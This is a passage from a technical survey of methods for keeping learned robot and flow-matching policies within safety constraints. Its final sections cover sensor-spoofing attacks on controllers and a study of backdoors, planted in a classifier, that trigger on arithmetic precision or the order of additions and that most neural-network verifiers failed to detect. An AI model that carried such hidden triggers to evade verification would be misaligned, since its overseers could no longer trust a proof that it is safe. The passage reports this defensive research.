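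CAffNet satisfies the constraints exactly, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The drone's five one-sided limits give 15, while an arm with seven joints and 20 limits would have 137,979. In a test by Zhao and colleagues with five outputs, CAffNet took about 1,300 ms for 1,000 problems, compared with 1.8 ms for HardNet and 25,700 ms for a conventional optimiser. HardNet broke nearly all the equality constraints in that test, which had more constraints than its formula allows. A reduced version of CAffNet that skips most intermediate combinations took 714 ms and gave the same results.

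They also trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal among three obstacles. CAffNet came close to the goal without breaking a limit, while HardNet and a network trained with a penalty hit obstacles. When they trained an ordinary network and added the layer only afterwards, the robot got stuck beside an obstacle. This supports training through the layer, since a network trained without it never had to learn a way around the obstacles.

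The nearest candidate can switch suddenly from one edge to another, so two similar states may produce quite different commands. Zhao and colleagues state that the safety guarantee still holds despite these jumps, but a motor may not respond well to them.

### Constraint layers that iterate

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) describes a projection layer that handles curved convex sets as well as polytopes. The layer adds an extra variable for each limited quantity, which splits the constraints into a set of equations and a set of simple bounds. Projecting onto either set alone is easy. The layer alternates between the two projections and combines the results so that they converge to the nearest point that satisfies both sets. It stops after a fixed number of rounds and returns the point from the last projection onto the equations, so the equations hold exactly and the inequalities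 hold to within a tolerance.

The program can compute the gradient without storing every round. Another round would not change the converged point, and differentiating this condition gives a system of linear equations whose solution gives the gradient. This gradient approximates that of an ordinary projection, including its zeros.

On a problem with 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints, Grontas and colleagues measured 6.3 ms per solution for Πnet and about 10 seconds for a conventional solver. For a batch of 1,024 problems, Πnet took 0.28 seconds and the solver about three hours. They counted a solution as successful if it broke no constraint by more than 0.001 and was within 5% of the optimum, and Πnet was well within both limits. They also planned paths for groups of vehicles, but left out collision avoidance because it would have made the allowed set non-convex.

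Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, deal with nonlinear constraints. In each round, their layer replaces the constraints with straight-line approximations at the current output and moves by

−Jᵀ (JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r

Here r is the vector of violations, J contains the gradients of the constraints, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number that damps the step. Without damping, the layer must move parallel to the boundaries of constraints that already hold, and it may never reach the allowed set.

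The vehicle's stopping-distance constraint, a² + 14a + 12 ≤ 0, is nonlinear. Starting from a = 0 with ε = 0.3, the layer's first three rounds give −0.856, −0.9168 and −0.917237. The boundary is at −0.9172375, so the third result is very close but still violates the constraint. An engineer should therefore tighten the limit slightly before using such a layer, and check the remaining violation before executing the action.

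Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks by at least a constant factor per round if the constraints are smooth, their slopes do not vanish while a violation remains, and ε is large enough. A larger ε makes the steps smaller. For the braking constraint, the theorem would require ε above 110, although 0.3 works well here.

The test problem was to plan ten steps for a wheeled robot near an obstacle, with 50 variables and 80 constraints. After 500 rounds, the plans' objective values averaged 1.4% above the optimum. The largest violation was 0.006 for the obstacle constraints and 0.058 for the equations of motion. Violations of the equations of motion also matter for safety, because the robot won't follow a planned path that breaks them.

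| Layer | Constraints it can handle | Satisfaction | Work per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Independent linear limits, at most one two-sided limit per output | Exact | One formula |
| CAffNet | Any number of linear limits | Exact | One formula per combination of limits |
| Πnet | Convex sets | Equations exact, inequalities to a tolerance | Many rounds of simple projections |
| HardNet++ | Smooth nonlinear constraints | To a tolerance, under conditions | Many rounds, each solving linear equations |

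Even "exact" here means exact apart from rounding errors, and all four layers need a non-empty allowed set.

### Shields and rejection

A *shield* checks each proposed action and replaces a forbidden one, usually with the action of a backup controller. *Rejection*, as in ARAM, draws new actions until one is allowed. Both work for any constraint that a program can check, even if the set of allowed actions has holes or several separate pieces. Min and Azizan object that shields separate learning from enforcement, which often lowers performance, and that they usually provide no gradient.

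Suppose a shield replaces every forbidden acceleration with full braking. At 7 m and 3 m/s, the proposals −0.9, 0 and 2 all make the vehicle brake at 2 m/s². A critic trained on proposals correctly learns that they have the same value, so its gradient is zero across the forbidden range, and its estimate jumps at −0.918, where that range begins. Training then doesn't discourage the policy from proposing forbidden actions, and the policy becomes dangerous if someone removes the shield. A critic trained on executed actions avoids the jump, but its training data contains no forbidden actions, so its estimates for them are unreliable. Penalising each intervention helps in both cases.

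The worst option is to record full braking as if the network had output it. An algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of past actions would then wrongly attribute the result of braking, good or bad, to the network.

Rejection causes a less obvious bias. If the vehicle's policy draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, only 15.7% of the draws fall in the allowed interval, and the executed accelerations average −1.33 m/s². A basic policy-gradient rule shifts the mean in proportion to the return times the difference between the action and the mean. If every allowed action earns −10, the returns give no reason to move the mean, but the average update is still −10 × −1.33 = +13.3 times the learning rate. This pushes the mean towards acceleration and makes rejections more frequent.

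As with the ambulance allocations, the update rule has to account for rejected draws. The executed actions have density π(a|s)/p(s), where p(s) is the probability that a draw is allowed, and including the gradient of log p(s) in the update removes the bias exactly. Subtracting an accurate estimate of the state's value from the return also removes the bias on average, but such estimates are poor early in training.

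### Flow policies and PPO

Robotics researchers often train with PPO, which collects a batch of actions and then adjusts their probabilities. It compares the new and old policies through the ratio π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s), and its objective offers no further gain once a change moves this ratio too far from 1. With a frozen constraint map, both densities contain the same determinant, which cancels to leave μ_new(z|s)/μ_old(z|s). PPO can therefore use such a map without computing the determinant for its ratio.

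Training can become unstable if the flow itself keeps learning. *NFPO* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a flow with four coupling layers and no safety limits as the policy for a simulated humanoid robot. Performance improved at first, but the determinant grew until the numbers overflowed and training crashed. A flexible flow can raise the probability of each successful action separately by concentrating density around it, and the exponential in each coupling layer can easily produce extreme scaling.

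They fixed this by replacing the scaling factor exp(k) with exp(0.5 tanh(k)), which keeps the factor between 0.61 and 1.65. Removing the scaling did not perform well enough. Clipping k also worked but was more sensitive to the chosen limit.

Shi and colleagues compared the stabilised flow with Gaussian policies over ten random seeds. The flow matched or beat them on walking tasks, with the clearest gains on humanoid robots. Results on manipulation tasks were mixed. The flow policies also worked on real robots. Training took about 19% longer. Adding noise to the actions during training, which Ghugare and Eysenbach had found useful for flows trained on fixed datasets, made performance worse and caused training on one difficult task to crash about a quarter of the way through.

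FlowPG and CV-Flow avoid this instability by freezing their flows. Anyone who adapts a learned constraint map during training should bound its scaling in the same way, and must recheck its accuracy after each change.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Guarantee | Gradient | Run-time cost | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint map | Exact if hand-written and correct; a learned map needs a check and a fallback | Never exactly zero, but small near the limits | Usually a short formula; more for a learned flow | Mostly convex or star-shaped sets by hand; more complex sets if learned |
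| Projection | Exact or to a tolerance, depending on the layer | Full for allowed outputs; zero in some directions for forbidden ones | From one formula to hundreds of rounds | Linear or convex; less reliable for others |
| Shield or rejection | Exact if the check is correct and an allowed action is available | None through the replacement; rejection needs a correction | One check and a backup action, or repeated draws | Anything a program can check |
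| Penalty | None | Available wherever the penalty changes smoothly | None | Any violation that can be measured |

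## Keeping flow-matching robot policies within limits

Many recent robot policies generate their actions by *flow matching*, which replaces the short chain of invertible maps with many small steps along a learned velocity field. One example is π0.5, a pretrained model from the company Physical Intelligence. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's next 50 commands at once, a sequence called an *action chunk*. The robot carries out part of the chunk, and then the model generates a new one.

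### From a random point to an action

Training pairs a random starting point x₀ with an action x₁ from a recorded demonstration. The straight line between them passes through

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

at time t, which runs from 0 to 1. The velocity along this line is always x₁ − x₀. The network receives x_t, t and the robot's observations, and learns to output the velocity. For the braking vehicle, suppose the random point is −1.8 m/s² and the demonstrated acceleration is −1.2. Halfway along, the point is at −1.5, and the network learns to output 0.6 there. Lines from other pairs cross the same point with other velocities, so the network ends up learning their average.

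To generate an action, the program draws a random point and moves it N times, each time by the network's velocity divided by N. N is typically between 10 and 200.

Computing the density of the result takes more work than with FlowPG's coupling layers, which need only a few scaling factors, because the density depends on how the velocity field stretches space along the whole path. A chunk of 50 commands with 14 numbers each has 700 components, so the exact calculation needs 700 partial derivatives of a large network at every step. This makes flow matching awkward for Soft Actor-Critic, which needs densities throughout training. The robot policies in this section learn by imitating demonstrations, which doesn't require densities.

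### Why safe demonstrations are not enough

A flow-matching policy can break a limit even if every demonstration respects it. In the PolyFlow paper, Ma and colleagues distinguish two causes. *Fitting error* means the network has not learned the velocities exactly. If many demonstrations brake at 0.92 m/s² and the network is off by 0.01, the vehicle brakes at 0.91 and hits the wall. *Integration error* comes from moving in steps of finite size. With a single step, the point lands on the average of all the demonstrated actions. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average goes straight through it. With smaller steps, the point can end up on one side.

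A maze experiment separated numerical error from fitting error. A flow trained for a million steps on only collision-free paths generated new paths with an accurate numerical integration method. With 10 integration steps, 75.5% of the new paths were safe, and with 100 steps 94.5% were. Using 500 steps brought no further improvement, so the remaining failures were probably due to fitting error. With small steps for the first nine tenths of the integration and a single large step for the rest, only 79% of the paths were safe. The end of the integration is sensitive because the demonstrated actions may lie close to a limit.

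In September 2026, the same group measured the problem on π0.5. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, trained the model on 300 successful demonstrations for each of four tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. They took the position limits of the 12 arm joints from the demonstrations themselves, using the lowest and highest value of each joint, so the training data lay inside the limits by construction. Then they counted the steps at which the trained model stayed inside:

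| Task | Steps within the position limits | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a pot | 83.6% | 100% |
| Hang a mug | 64.6% | 21% |
| Place an empty cup | 37.0% | 90% |
| Place a shoe | 20.4% | 90% |

The figure for the shoe is based on a strict measure, which counts a step as a violation if even one joint is outside its range by any amount. If the 12 joints were independent, each could be within its range about 88% of the time and all 12 would be within range in only 20.4% of steps. Several of the limits are also exactly zero, presumably because those joints rest at one end of their range, where even the smallest error counts. The paper doesn't give the size of the violations, but the result shows that filtering the training data can't replace a constraint.

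The gap can be much larger when the constraint is complicated. In *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation*, Huan, Lu and Aeron (2026) trained a flow on solutions of a chaotic physical equation, but only 14% of the generated samples satisfied the equation to within the chosen tolerance.

### PolyFlow

PolyFlow builds the limits into every step. It requires the allowed set to be a polytope and the random starting point to lie inside it. In each of its steps, usually ten, the network outputs a direction d and a number γ between 0 and 1, called the gate. The program follows the direction from the current point x until it hits the boundary at a point z. It finds z with the same search for the first boundary hit as the gauge map. The new point is

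x + γ (z − x)

The drone near the wall must again keep a₁ between −2 and −0.5, a₂ between −2 and 2, and a₂ − a₁ at 3 or less. If the current point is (−1, 0) and the direction is (−0.4, 0.8), the ray reaches the limit on a₂ − a₁ at (−1.67, 1.33). A gate of 0.5 moves the point halfway there, to (−1.33, 0.67). If the next direction is (1, 0), the ray reaches the limit on a₁ at (−0.5, 0.67), and a gate of 0.6 moves the point to (−0.83, 0.67). The path can bend because PolyFlow measures from the current point, rather than from a fixed centre as the gauge map does.

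The proof that the point stays inside is short. The new point can also be written as

(1 − γ) x + γ z

which lies on the straight line between x and z. Both ends are in the allowed set, which is convex, so the new point is in it too. In terms of a single limit F·a ≤ g, both F·x and F·z are at most g, so their weighted average is too. The starting point is inside, so by induction every later point is inside as well. The proof uses nothing about the network except that γ is between 0 and 1. Fitting error can still make the action a poor one, and the number of steps no longer affects safety.

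The restriction reduces expressiveness only slightly. With the right direction and gate, the policy can move from any allowed point to any other in one step, except to points on the boundary, because the sigmoid that produces γ never quite reaches 1. Ma and colleagues also prove that the ideal update is safe. If the starting points and demonstrations all lie in the set, each training line lies in it too, and so does any average over the lines, because the set is convex. So the network never has to learn an update that its last layer can't produce. This second proof fails if the demonstrations contain violations, but the first one still holds.

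Using the exact boundary matters for safety. When Ma and colleagues replaced the search for the first hit with a smooth weighted average of all hits, the share of safe samples on one task fell from 100% to 70.5%.

### Safe plans and safe robots

The Hopper experiments use a simulated one-legged robot. At each control step, the policy generates a plan of 100 future states and actions. The simple version of the task sets a maximum height for the robot, adjusted slightly for its vertical speed. The complex version tightens that maximum and adds a minimum height and limits on vertical speed. The demonstrations came from a policy that ignored all these limits. SafeFlow corrects each step with barrier functions.

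| | Unconstrained flow | PolyFlow | SafeFlow | GaugeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: safe plans | 75.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simple: time for 200 plans | 0.698 s | 0.075 s | 0.833 s | 0.867 s |
| Simple: average return | 2,450 | 3,187 | 2,628 | 2,473 |
| Complex: safe plans | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex: time for 200 plans | 0.698 s | 0.081 s | 15.125 s | 0.878 s |
| Complex: average return | 2,450 | 2,949 | 2,397 | 2,851 |

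PolyFlow is faster because it takes 10 steps where the others take 200, although each of its steps takes about twice as long as a GaugeFlow step. SafeFlow slows down so much on the complex version because it must solve an optimisation problem at each step when there are more than two constraints. The returns are averages over ten runs with standard deviations between about 750 and 950, so the difference between PolyFlow and GaugeFlow on the complex version is not meaningful.

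"Safe" in this table refers to the plans. When the robot carried out PolyFlow's plans, it still broke the limits of the complex version in up to 33% of time steps, compared with 35% for the unconstrained flow, although its largest violation was less than a third as big. The limits apply to the heights and speeds that the policy predicts, and the real motion differs from them. In the Half Cheetah task, Ma and colleagues limited the motor commands directly, and PolyFlow never broke a limit during execution, while the unconstrained flow did so in up to 69% of steps.

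A legged robot's foot slips unless the sideways force on it stays below the friction coefficient times the downward force. For a simulated four-legged robot, Ma and colleagues used the equations of motion to turn this limit into a polytope of allowed commands, which changes with the robot's posture. They also gave the network a description of the current polytope. The safety proof doesn't require this description, but without it the robot's episodes were about a quarter shorter and it followed its commands less accurately. In tasks with fixed limits, the description made little difference.

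PolyFlow can't handle non-convex sets directly, so for the maze, Ma and colleagues divided the free space into overlapping rectangles and assigned each point of the path to one of them. All of PolyFlow's paths were safe by this measure, compared with 96.5% of SafeFlow's with 200 steps and 53% with 10.

### Flow matching behind an invertible map

*Gauge flow matching* instead uses the gauge map to turn the convex set of allowed actions into a ball. It runs the flow in the ball, reflects any point that overshoots the surface, and maps the final point back to an action, so the action is always allowed.

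In the ActSafeGuard experiments, GaugeFlow kept π0.5 within its position limits at every step and completed 75.0% of the tasks on average, compared with 75.25% for the unconstrained model. On the shoe task, however, success fell from 90% to 82%. Ma and colleagues suspect that changing the coordinates disrupts what the pretrained model has learned. They applied GaugeFlow only to fixed limits because they consider it unable to handle limits that depend on the state. But Tabas and Zhang's version of the map changes with the state of the power grid, so the map itself doesn't seem to prevent this.

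*Mirror flow matching* uses a different invertible function, a mirror map, which stretches the inside of a convex set over an unconstrained space. The flow runs in that space, and the inverse map brings every endpoint back into the set. Diffusion models used the same idea earlier, and Huan and colleagues included a mirror diffusion model in a test with a 20-dimensional ball. All its samples were inside the ball, compared with 90.9% for ordinary flow matching, although they matched the target distribution less well. As with FlowPG, learning the map means that samples are no longer guaranteed to stay in the set, and a method that learns the mirror map with a neural network kept 99.7% of them inside the ball.

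### Correcting the flow while it runs

The methods above change how the policy is trained. An engineer with an existing policy may prefer to leave it unchanged and correct its steps as it generates an action.

*SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) generates a rough path with the flow, then uses a barrier function to push it towards the safe set. Its safety certificate depends on the assumptions behind the barrier function. Other researchers tested the method on a robot arm that had to take a cube from a shelf among new obstacles. It reduced collisions from 80% of attempts to 8%, but the arm completed the task without a collision in only 44.7% of attempts.

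*HardFlow* (Li, Alim and Azizan, 2025) constrains only the final point of the flow, because the robot doesn't execute the intermediate points. At each step, it predicts where the flow will end, finds a nearby end that satisfies the constraints, and adjusts the current point to match. Suppose the vehicle's flow is halfway, at −1.0 m/s², with a flow velocity of 1.2. Following a straight line at that velocity, it would end at −0.4, which is forbidden, and tracing the line backwards gives a start of −1.6. The nearest allowed end is −0.918, so HardFlow moves the point to −1.26, halfway between −1.6 and −0.918, and continues from there. The last step outputs the solver's answer itself, which satisfies the constraints if the solver succeeds. Success is not certain when the constraints are non-convex.

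Li and colleagues tested HardFlow on a simulated arm that weaves between pillars, with extra obstacles that were not in the demonstrations. Over 50 trials, the unconstrained policy avoided collisions in 6% and HardFlow avoided them in all 50. The collision-free rate was 46% when projecting the point at every step and 76% when projecting only in the later steps. HardFlow took 0.19 seconds per plan, about three times as long as the unconstrained policy. Its 50 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

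They conclude that constraining the early steps is too restrictive. But PolyFlow constrains them and works well, probably because it starts inside the set and its network learned to move within it. Projection interferes with a flow whose network never had to learn this.

ActSafeGuard keeps the early constraint but changes the policy as little as possible, and it has no gate to learn. If the policy's step stays inside the limits, ActSafeGuard leaves it alone. Otherwise, it shortens the step so that it ends on the boundary. The proof is the same as for PolyFlow, and it doesn't need the set to be convex, because the point never travels beyond the first boundary it meets. Ma and colleagues used ActSafeGuard on a real robot to keep the gripper inside an L-shaped corridor.

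ActSafeGuard shortens steps in the same way during training. When a step is too long, lengthening it further doesn't change the end point, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The remaining gradient moves the end point along the boundary. The braking vehicle's action has only one component, so there is no direction along the boundary to move in, and ActSafeGuard gives the same zero gradient as clipping.

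With position limits, ActSafeGuard completed 80.25% of the tasks on average, compared with 74.75% for projection and 77.25% for clipping the finished chunk. All three stayed within the limits at every step. Most of ActSafeGuard's advantage over the unconstrained model came from the mug task, where success rose from 21% to 34%.

### Safe actions that fail the task

A corrected action can satisfy every constraint and still fail at the task. Ma and colleagues trained a version of ActSafeGuard in which no gradient passed through the shortening factor. With limits on both position and speed, this version obeyed every limit, but its success on the shoe task fell from 98% to 3%. On the cup task, which had only position limits, success fell by just two percentage points. Speed limits tie each command to the one before it, so the correction keeps shortening the steps of a policy that hasn't learned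 to work with them.

Engineers can't train a policy through the correction if the constraint becomes known only once the robot is in use. For example, someone may leave a wine glass next to the drawer that the robot has to open. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, presented at a robotics conference in November 2026) addresses this case. Its goal is to find actions that avoid the glass but that the original policy might plausibly have produced, because only that policy has been trained to open the drawer.

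CS-Pi lets the policy generate a chunk and projects it onto the safe set, but doesn't execute the result. It mixes the projected chunk with fresh noise and runs the policy again from there. The projected chunk gets the weight

n = k / (k + δ)

and the noise gets the rest. Here δ is the distance that the projection moved the chunk, and k is a constant. With k = 50 and a distance of 5, the mixture is 91% projected chunk and 9% noise, so the policy makes a small repair. With a distance of 50, half of it is noise, and the policy may switch to a different route. The loop ends when the policy produces a chunk that is safe without correction. If that doesn't happen within a fixed number of rounds, the program can execute the last projection. A very small k amounts to rejection sampling and a very large one to plain projection.

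The main test was the shelf task, with 150 attempts per method:

| Method | Collisions | Reached the goal | Completed the task safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained policy | 80.0% | 75.3% | 3.3% |
| Gradient guidance | 0.7% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Rejection, up to 100 draws | 38.7% | 68.0% | 34.7% |
| Projection | 6.0% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| CS-Pi | 3.3% | 84.7% | 81.3% |

*Gradient guidance* nudges each step of the flow away from the obstacles. It had the fewest collisions of any method, mostly because it moved the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacles, so choosing a method by collisions alone would lead to the wrong choice.

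Projection did less harm in a simpler task, steering a point around obstacles in a plane, where it completed 99.8% of attempts safely and CS-Pi completed 99.0%. On a real robot arm, CS-Pi succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts and projection in 8, but there were too few attempts to show which is better. CS-Pi took about twice as long per step as the unconstrained policy.

Bhattacharya and colleagues have not proved that the loop converges. The final projection enforces the constraint, and its reliability depends on the search for the nearest safe action and on the accuracy of the obstacle description, which on the real arm came from a camera.

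### When a checker only answers yes or no

Projection and ray shooting both need a description of the allowed set. For a robot arm among obstacles, there may only be a collision checker. *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) adapts ActSafeGuard to this case. The program checks evenly spaced points along each proposed step. If one is forbidden, it repeatedly halves the interval between the last allowed point and the first forbidden one to narrow down where the boundary is, and stops at an allowed point. During training, it also checks pairs of points on opposite sides of the boundary to estimate which way the boundary faces, and uses this estimate to approximate the gradient.

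The test task was moving a bottle past another bottle, with 30 attempts per method. Every step the constrained policy took was safe, compared with 78% of steps for the unconstrained π0.5. The constrained policy succeeded 11 times and the unconstrained one 13 times, so the constraints reduced success little, if at all. Generating a chunk took 1.345 seconds instead of 0.071, which is a long pause for a robot in motion. Without the approximate gradient, the constrained policy succeeded 8 times.

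The guarantee covers only the arm positions that the program has checked, not the motion between successive positions or obstacles missing from the program's data. In the experiment, the program had exact information from the simulator.

Huan and colleagues use yes-or-no answers about whether a sample is allowed, but only during training. The engineer sets a target, such as 99.5% of samples allowed, and a Lagrange multiplier increases the penalty for violations until the flow meets it. A second network predicts whether a half-finished sample will end up allowed, which provides the gradient that a yes-or-no answer lacks. In a two-dimensional test, 99.51% of samples were allowed, compared with 96.37% for ordinary flow matching and 98.74% for a flow trained only on allowed samples. On the chaotic equation, the share rose from 14% to 98%. The method makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them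 out, because nothing checks the output afterwards.

### Which methods guarantee what

| Method | Constraints | Guarantee for the generated action or plan |
|---|---|---|
| PolyFlow | Polytopes, including ones that change with the state | Exact |
| Gauge flow matching | Convex or star-shaped sets, so far fixed ones | Exact |
| Mirror maps | Convex sets with a known mirror map | Exact; none if the map is learned |
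| ActSafeGuard | Sets whose first boundary hit can be computed | Exact |
| SafeFlowMatcher | Sets with a suitable barrier function | Under the barrier function's assumptions |
| HardFlow | Constraints that a numerical solver can handle | If the last solve succeeds |
| CS-Pi | Sets with a computable projection, known only at deployment | To a tolerance, if the final projection is correct |
| Binary feasibility oracle | Anything a program can check | For each position checked |
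| Primal-dual flow matching | Anything a program can check during training | None; violations become rarer |

Even an exact guarantee covers only the chunk the policy has just generated. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that their policy can commit to a safe chunk that has no safe continuation. As with the braking vehicle, the engineer therefore has to derive the limits from an invariant set before applying any of these methods.

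## Checking a constrained policy before use

A hand-written constraint map comes with one guarantee: for every state s and every latent action z, the action f_s(z) lies in A(s), whatever the policy network's weights. But the guarantee is about numbers inside a computer. For the braking vehicle to stop before a real wall, five other things must also be true:

1. A(s) is correct, so no allowed action makes a crash unavoidable.
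2. A(s) never becomes empty, or the controller has a safe fallback if it does.
3. The sensors measure the state accurately enough.
4. The code computes the same values as the formula.
5. The brakes deliver the acceleration that the controller commands.

The engineer deals with the first two when deriving the constraint from an invariant set. The other three depend on the machine that runs the policy and can fail even if the mathematics is right.

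### Errors in the measured state

The map calculates the allowed set from the measured state. If the sensors put the vehicle at 7 m but can be wrong by 0.2 m, it may really be at 7.2 m. The engineer can allow for this by moving the wall 0.2 m closer in the formula. The stopping point must then lie before 9.8 m, which gives

a² + 14a + 15.2 ≤ 0

and shrinks the allowed set to [−2, −1.19]. The same calculation works for other errors:

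| Largest possible error | Allowed accelerations at 7 m and 3 m/s (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| None | −2 to −0.918 |
| 0.2 m in position | −2 to −1.19 |
| 0.1 m/s in speed | −2 to −1.16 |
| Both of these | −2 to −1.43 |
| 0.5 m in position | −2 to −1.62 |
| 0.75 m in position | −2 only |
| More than 0.75 m in position | None |

A speed error of 0.1 m/s restricts the policy almost as much as a 20 cm error in position, because it affects both the distance covered during the step and the stopping distance afterwards.

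Measurement errors can also make the allowed set empty when the vehicle can still stop in time. Suppose the sensor reads 7 m when the vehicle is at 7.2 m, and the policy brakes as gently as the map permits. After that step, full braking would stop the vehicle just before the wall. But if the next reading is 0.2 m too high, the worst case consistent with it is a stopping point beyond 10 m, so the allowed set is empty. A controller that falls back to full braking will still avoid the wall.

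A better controller also uses its earlier readings. After each step it predicts every position the vehicle could have reached, and keeps only those consistent with the new reading. The last action was safe for all the predicted positions, so full braking is still allowed for the ones that remain. This works as long as the prediction is accurate.

Rietz and colleagues avoided these problems because their simulator gave the agent its exact position. On a real robot, a position error would shift the box of allowed moves by the same amount, and the robot could clip a corner even while following the map.

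Sensor errors are harder to handle for an ordinary network than for the braking map, which needs only a different number in its formula. Marzari and colleagues describe the usual approach for a network, which is to verify the policy over a whole neighbourhood of each measured state. This requires a search through the network.

### Attackers who alter the observations

An attacker who controls the sensor readings can make the sensor error larger than any the engineer has allowed for. Suppose the vehicle is at 7 m, but the attacker makes the sensor report 5 m. At 3 m/s, the map then allows accelerations of up to 1.3 m/s². If the policy outputs that value, the vehicle hits the wall at 2.8 m/s, even if it brakes fully from the next step on. The controller logs no violations, because every action was allowed in the reported state.

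*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) examines attackers who know very little about the controller they target. They have a small set of recordings of it behaving safely, and they can practise in an environment with the same task. They then alter its sensor readings to make it break its safety limits. Training the policy to react less to small changes in its observations reduced the constraint violations the attacks caused. Adversarial training and contaminating the recordings gave inconsistent protection. The targets were policies trained with safety constraints, so the experiments don't directly measure how well a constraint map would resist these attacks.

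A map can limit the damage from an attack on the policy network if the map uses separate sensors. For example, the network might use camera images while the map uses a radar measurement of the gap. An attacker who fools the network with a sticker on the wall can change the latent action, but the map still turns it into an action that is allowed for the true gap. The attacker would have to falsify the radar measurement too to cause a crash.

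If the attacker can tamper with only some of the sensors, the controller can work out which states are plausible. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) requires the barrier-function condition to hold for every plausible state. Suppose three sensors report positions of 7, 7 and 5 m, and the attacker controls at most one. At least two of the readings must be genuine, so only 7 m is plausible. If there are only two sensors, and they report 7 and 5 m, both positions are plausible. The vehicle may then take only the actions allowed at both positions, which in this case are the actions allowed at 7 m.

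*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) adds ordinary measurement noise, which turns each plausible state into a small ball of states. It applies the method to a drone in simulation and experiments. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the method to general nonlinear systems.

An attacker can also exploit this caution. With two sensors, a single false reading of 7.8 m leaves the vehicle with no allowed action, so it brakes fully without needing to. That prevents a collision with the wall, but it could cause one with a car behind.

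### From formula to code

In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(z) rounds to exactly 1 from about z = 9, because 1 − tanh(z), which is about 2e^(−2z), is then less than half the spacing between the 32-bit numbers just below 1. That spacing is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In 64-bit arithmetic, the rounding starts at about z = 19.

The action then lies exactly on the limit. This is harmless for the braking vehicle if the engineer has rounded the limit inwards, because the constraint allows the vehicle to stop right at the wall. It's a problem if the constraint excludes its boundary, or if rounding errors in the midpoint and half-width push the action just past the limit.

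The program can guard against this by comparing the finished action, a, with the limits, since comparing two numbers involves no rounding. If the network outputs "not a number", every such comparison is false, so the rule "if a is above the upper limit, brake fully" lets that output through. Writing the rule as "unless a is between the limits, brake fully" catches it.

Rounding can also affect the measured state. Many neural networks run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. A position between 8 and 16 metres stored this way can be wrong by up to about 3 cm. In the 32-bit format the error is below a thousandth of a millimetre, so it makes sense to run the map in 32 bits even if the network uses 16.

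Mistakes in the formula or the code are more likely than rounding errors to cause a crash. The braking map has only two inputs, so an engineer can test it almost exhaustively. Gaps up to 50 m in steps of 1 cm and speeds up to 15 m/s in steps of 0.01 m/s give 7.5 million combinations. For each combination, a separate program simulates half a second at the map's upper limit followed by full braking, and checks that the vehicle stops before the wall. The other allowed actions brake harder, so they need no separate test. The test would quickly reveal the error in the formula for a_max at speeds below 1 m/s.

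The test can be extended to a proof that also covers the states between grid points. The grid divides the states into small boxes, and the most dangerous corner of each box has the smallest gap and the highest speed. From that corner, the program simulates the highest upper limit found anywhere in the box. If the vehicle stops in time, it also stops in time from every other state in the box. To pass this stricter test, the map needs a margin of about 3 cm at 3 m/s. The same approach would be infeasible for a controller with 48 sensor inputs.

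### Proofs that fail on the real computer

Engineers who rely on a verifier instead of a map also face a problem with arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if they contain every output the network can produce on the computer that runs it. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, including for the standard ways of computing bounds.

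The two differ because a computer rounds after each addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The order of the additions can also change the result, and graphics processors may change that order between runs.

Szász and colleagues built neurons that compute sums like this one to detect the precision or the order of additions. They inserted these neurons into a network that classifies handwritten digits and connected them to a backdoor that changes its answers. With the precision backdoor, the network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. One order backdoor was active on a graphics processor when the network classified images one at a time, but not when it classified them in batches of ten.

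They then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on these networks. Every configuration found the easiest order backdoor, but six missed the next one. All ten missed the precision backdoor and the hardest order backdoor. One of the verifiers was β-CROWN, which the winner of the verification competitions builds on.

These backdoors were planted, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a neuron with weights of exactly 2²⁴ and −2²⁴. The hardest one never became active in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. For a network trained in-house, rounding usually changes the output very little, and a small safety margin should cover the change. The attack is a more serious concern for someone who buys a network and relies on a verifier to show that it's safe.

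Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier. They expect that such a verifier would need a computer that always performs the same operations in the same order, and would have to reproduce that order and its rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding error has a known limit.

A backdoor in the policy network might make the vehicle useless, but it can't make a hand-written constraint map output an action that violates the constraints. The map's code is a few operations in a fixed order, so an engineer can bound its rounding error by hand.

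### Brakes that respond late

Even a correct command takes time to have an effect. If the brakes respond 0.1 s late, a vehicle moving at 3 m/s travels an extra 0.3 m. With this delay, a vehicle at 7 m that receives a command of −0.918 m/s² and then brakes fully would reach the wall at 1.1 m/s. The engineer can treat the delay as a position error of 0.3 m, which reduces the allowed set to [−2, −1.33]. The delay must include sensing and computing time, so a slow learned map or projection also reduces the allowed set.

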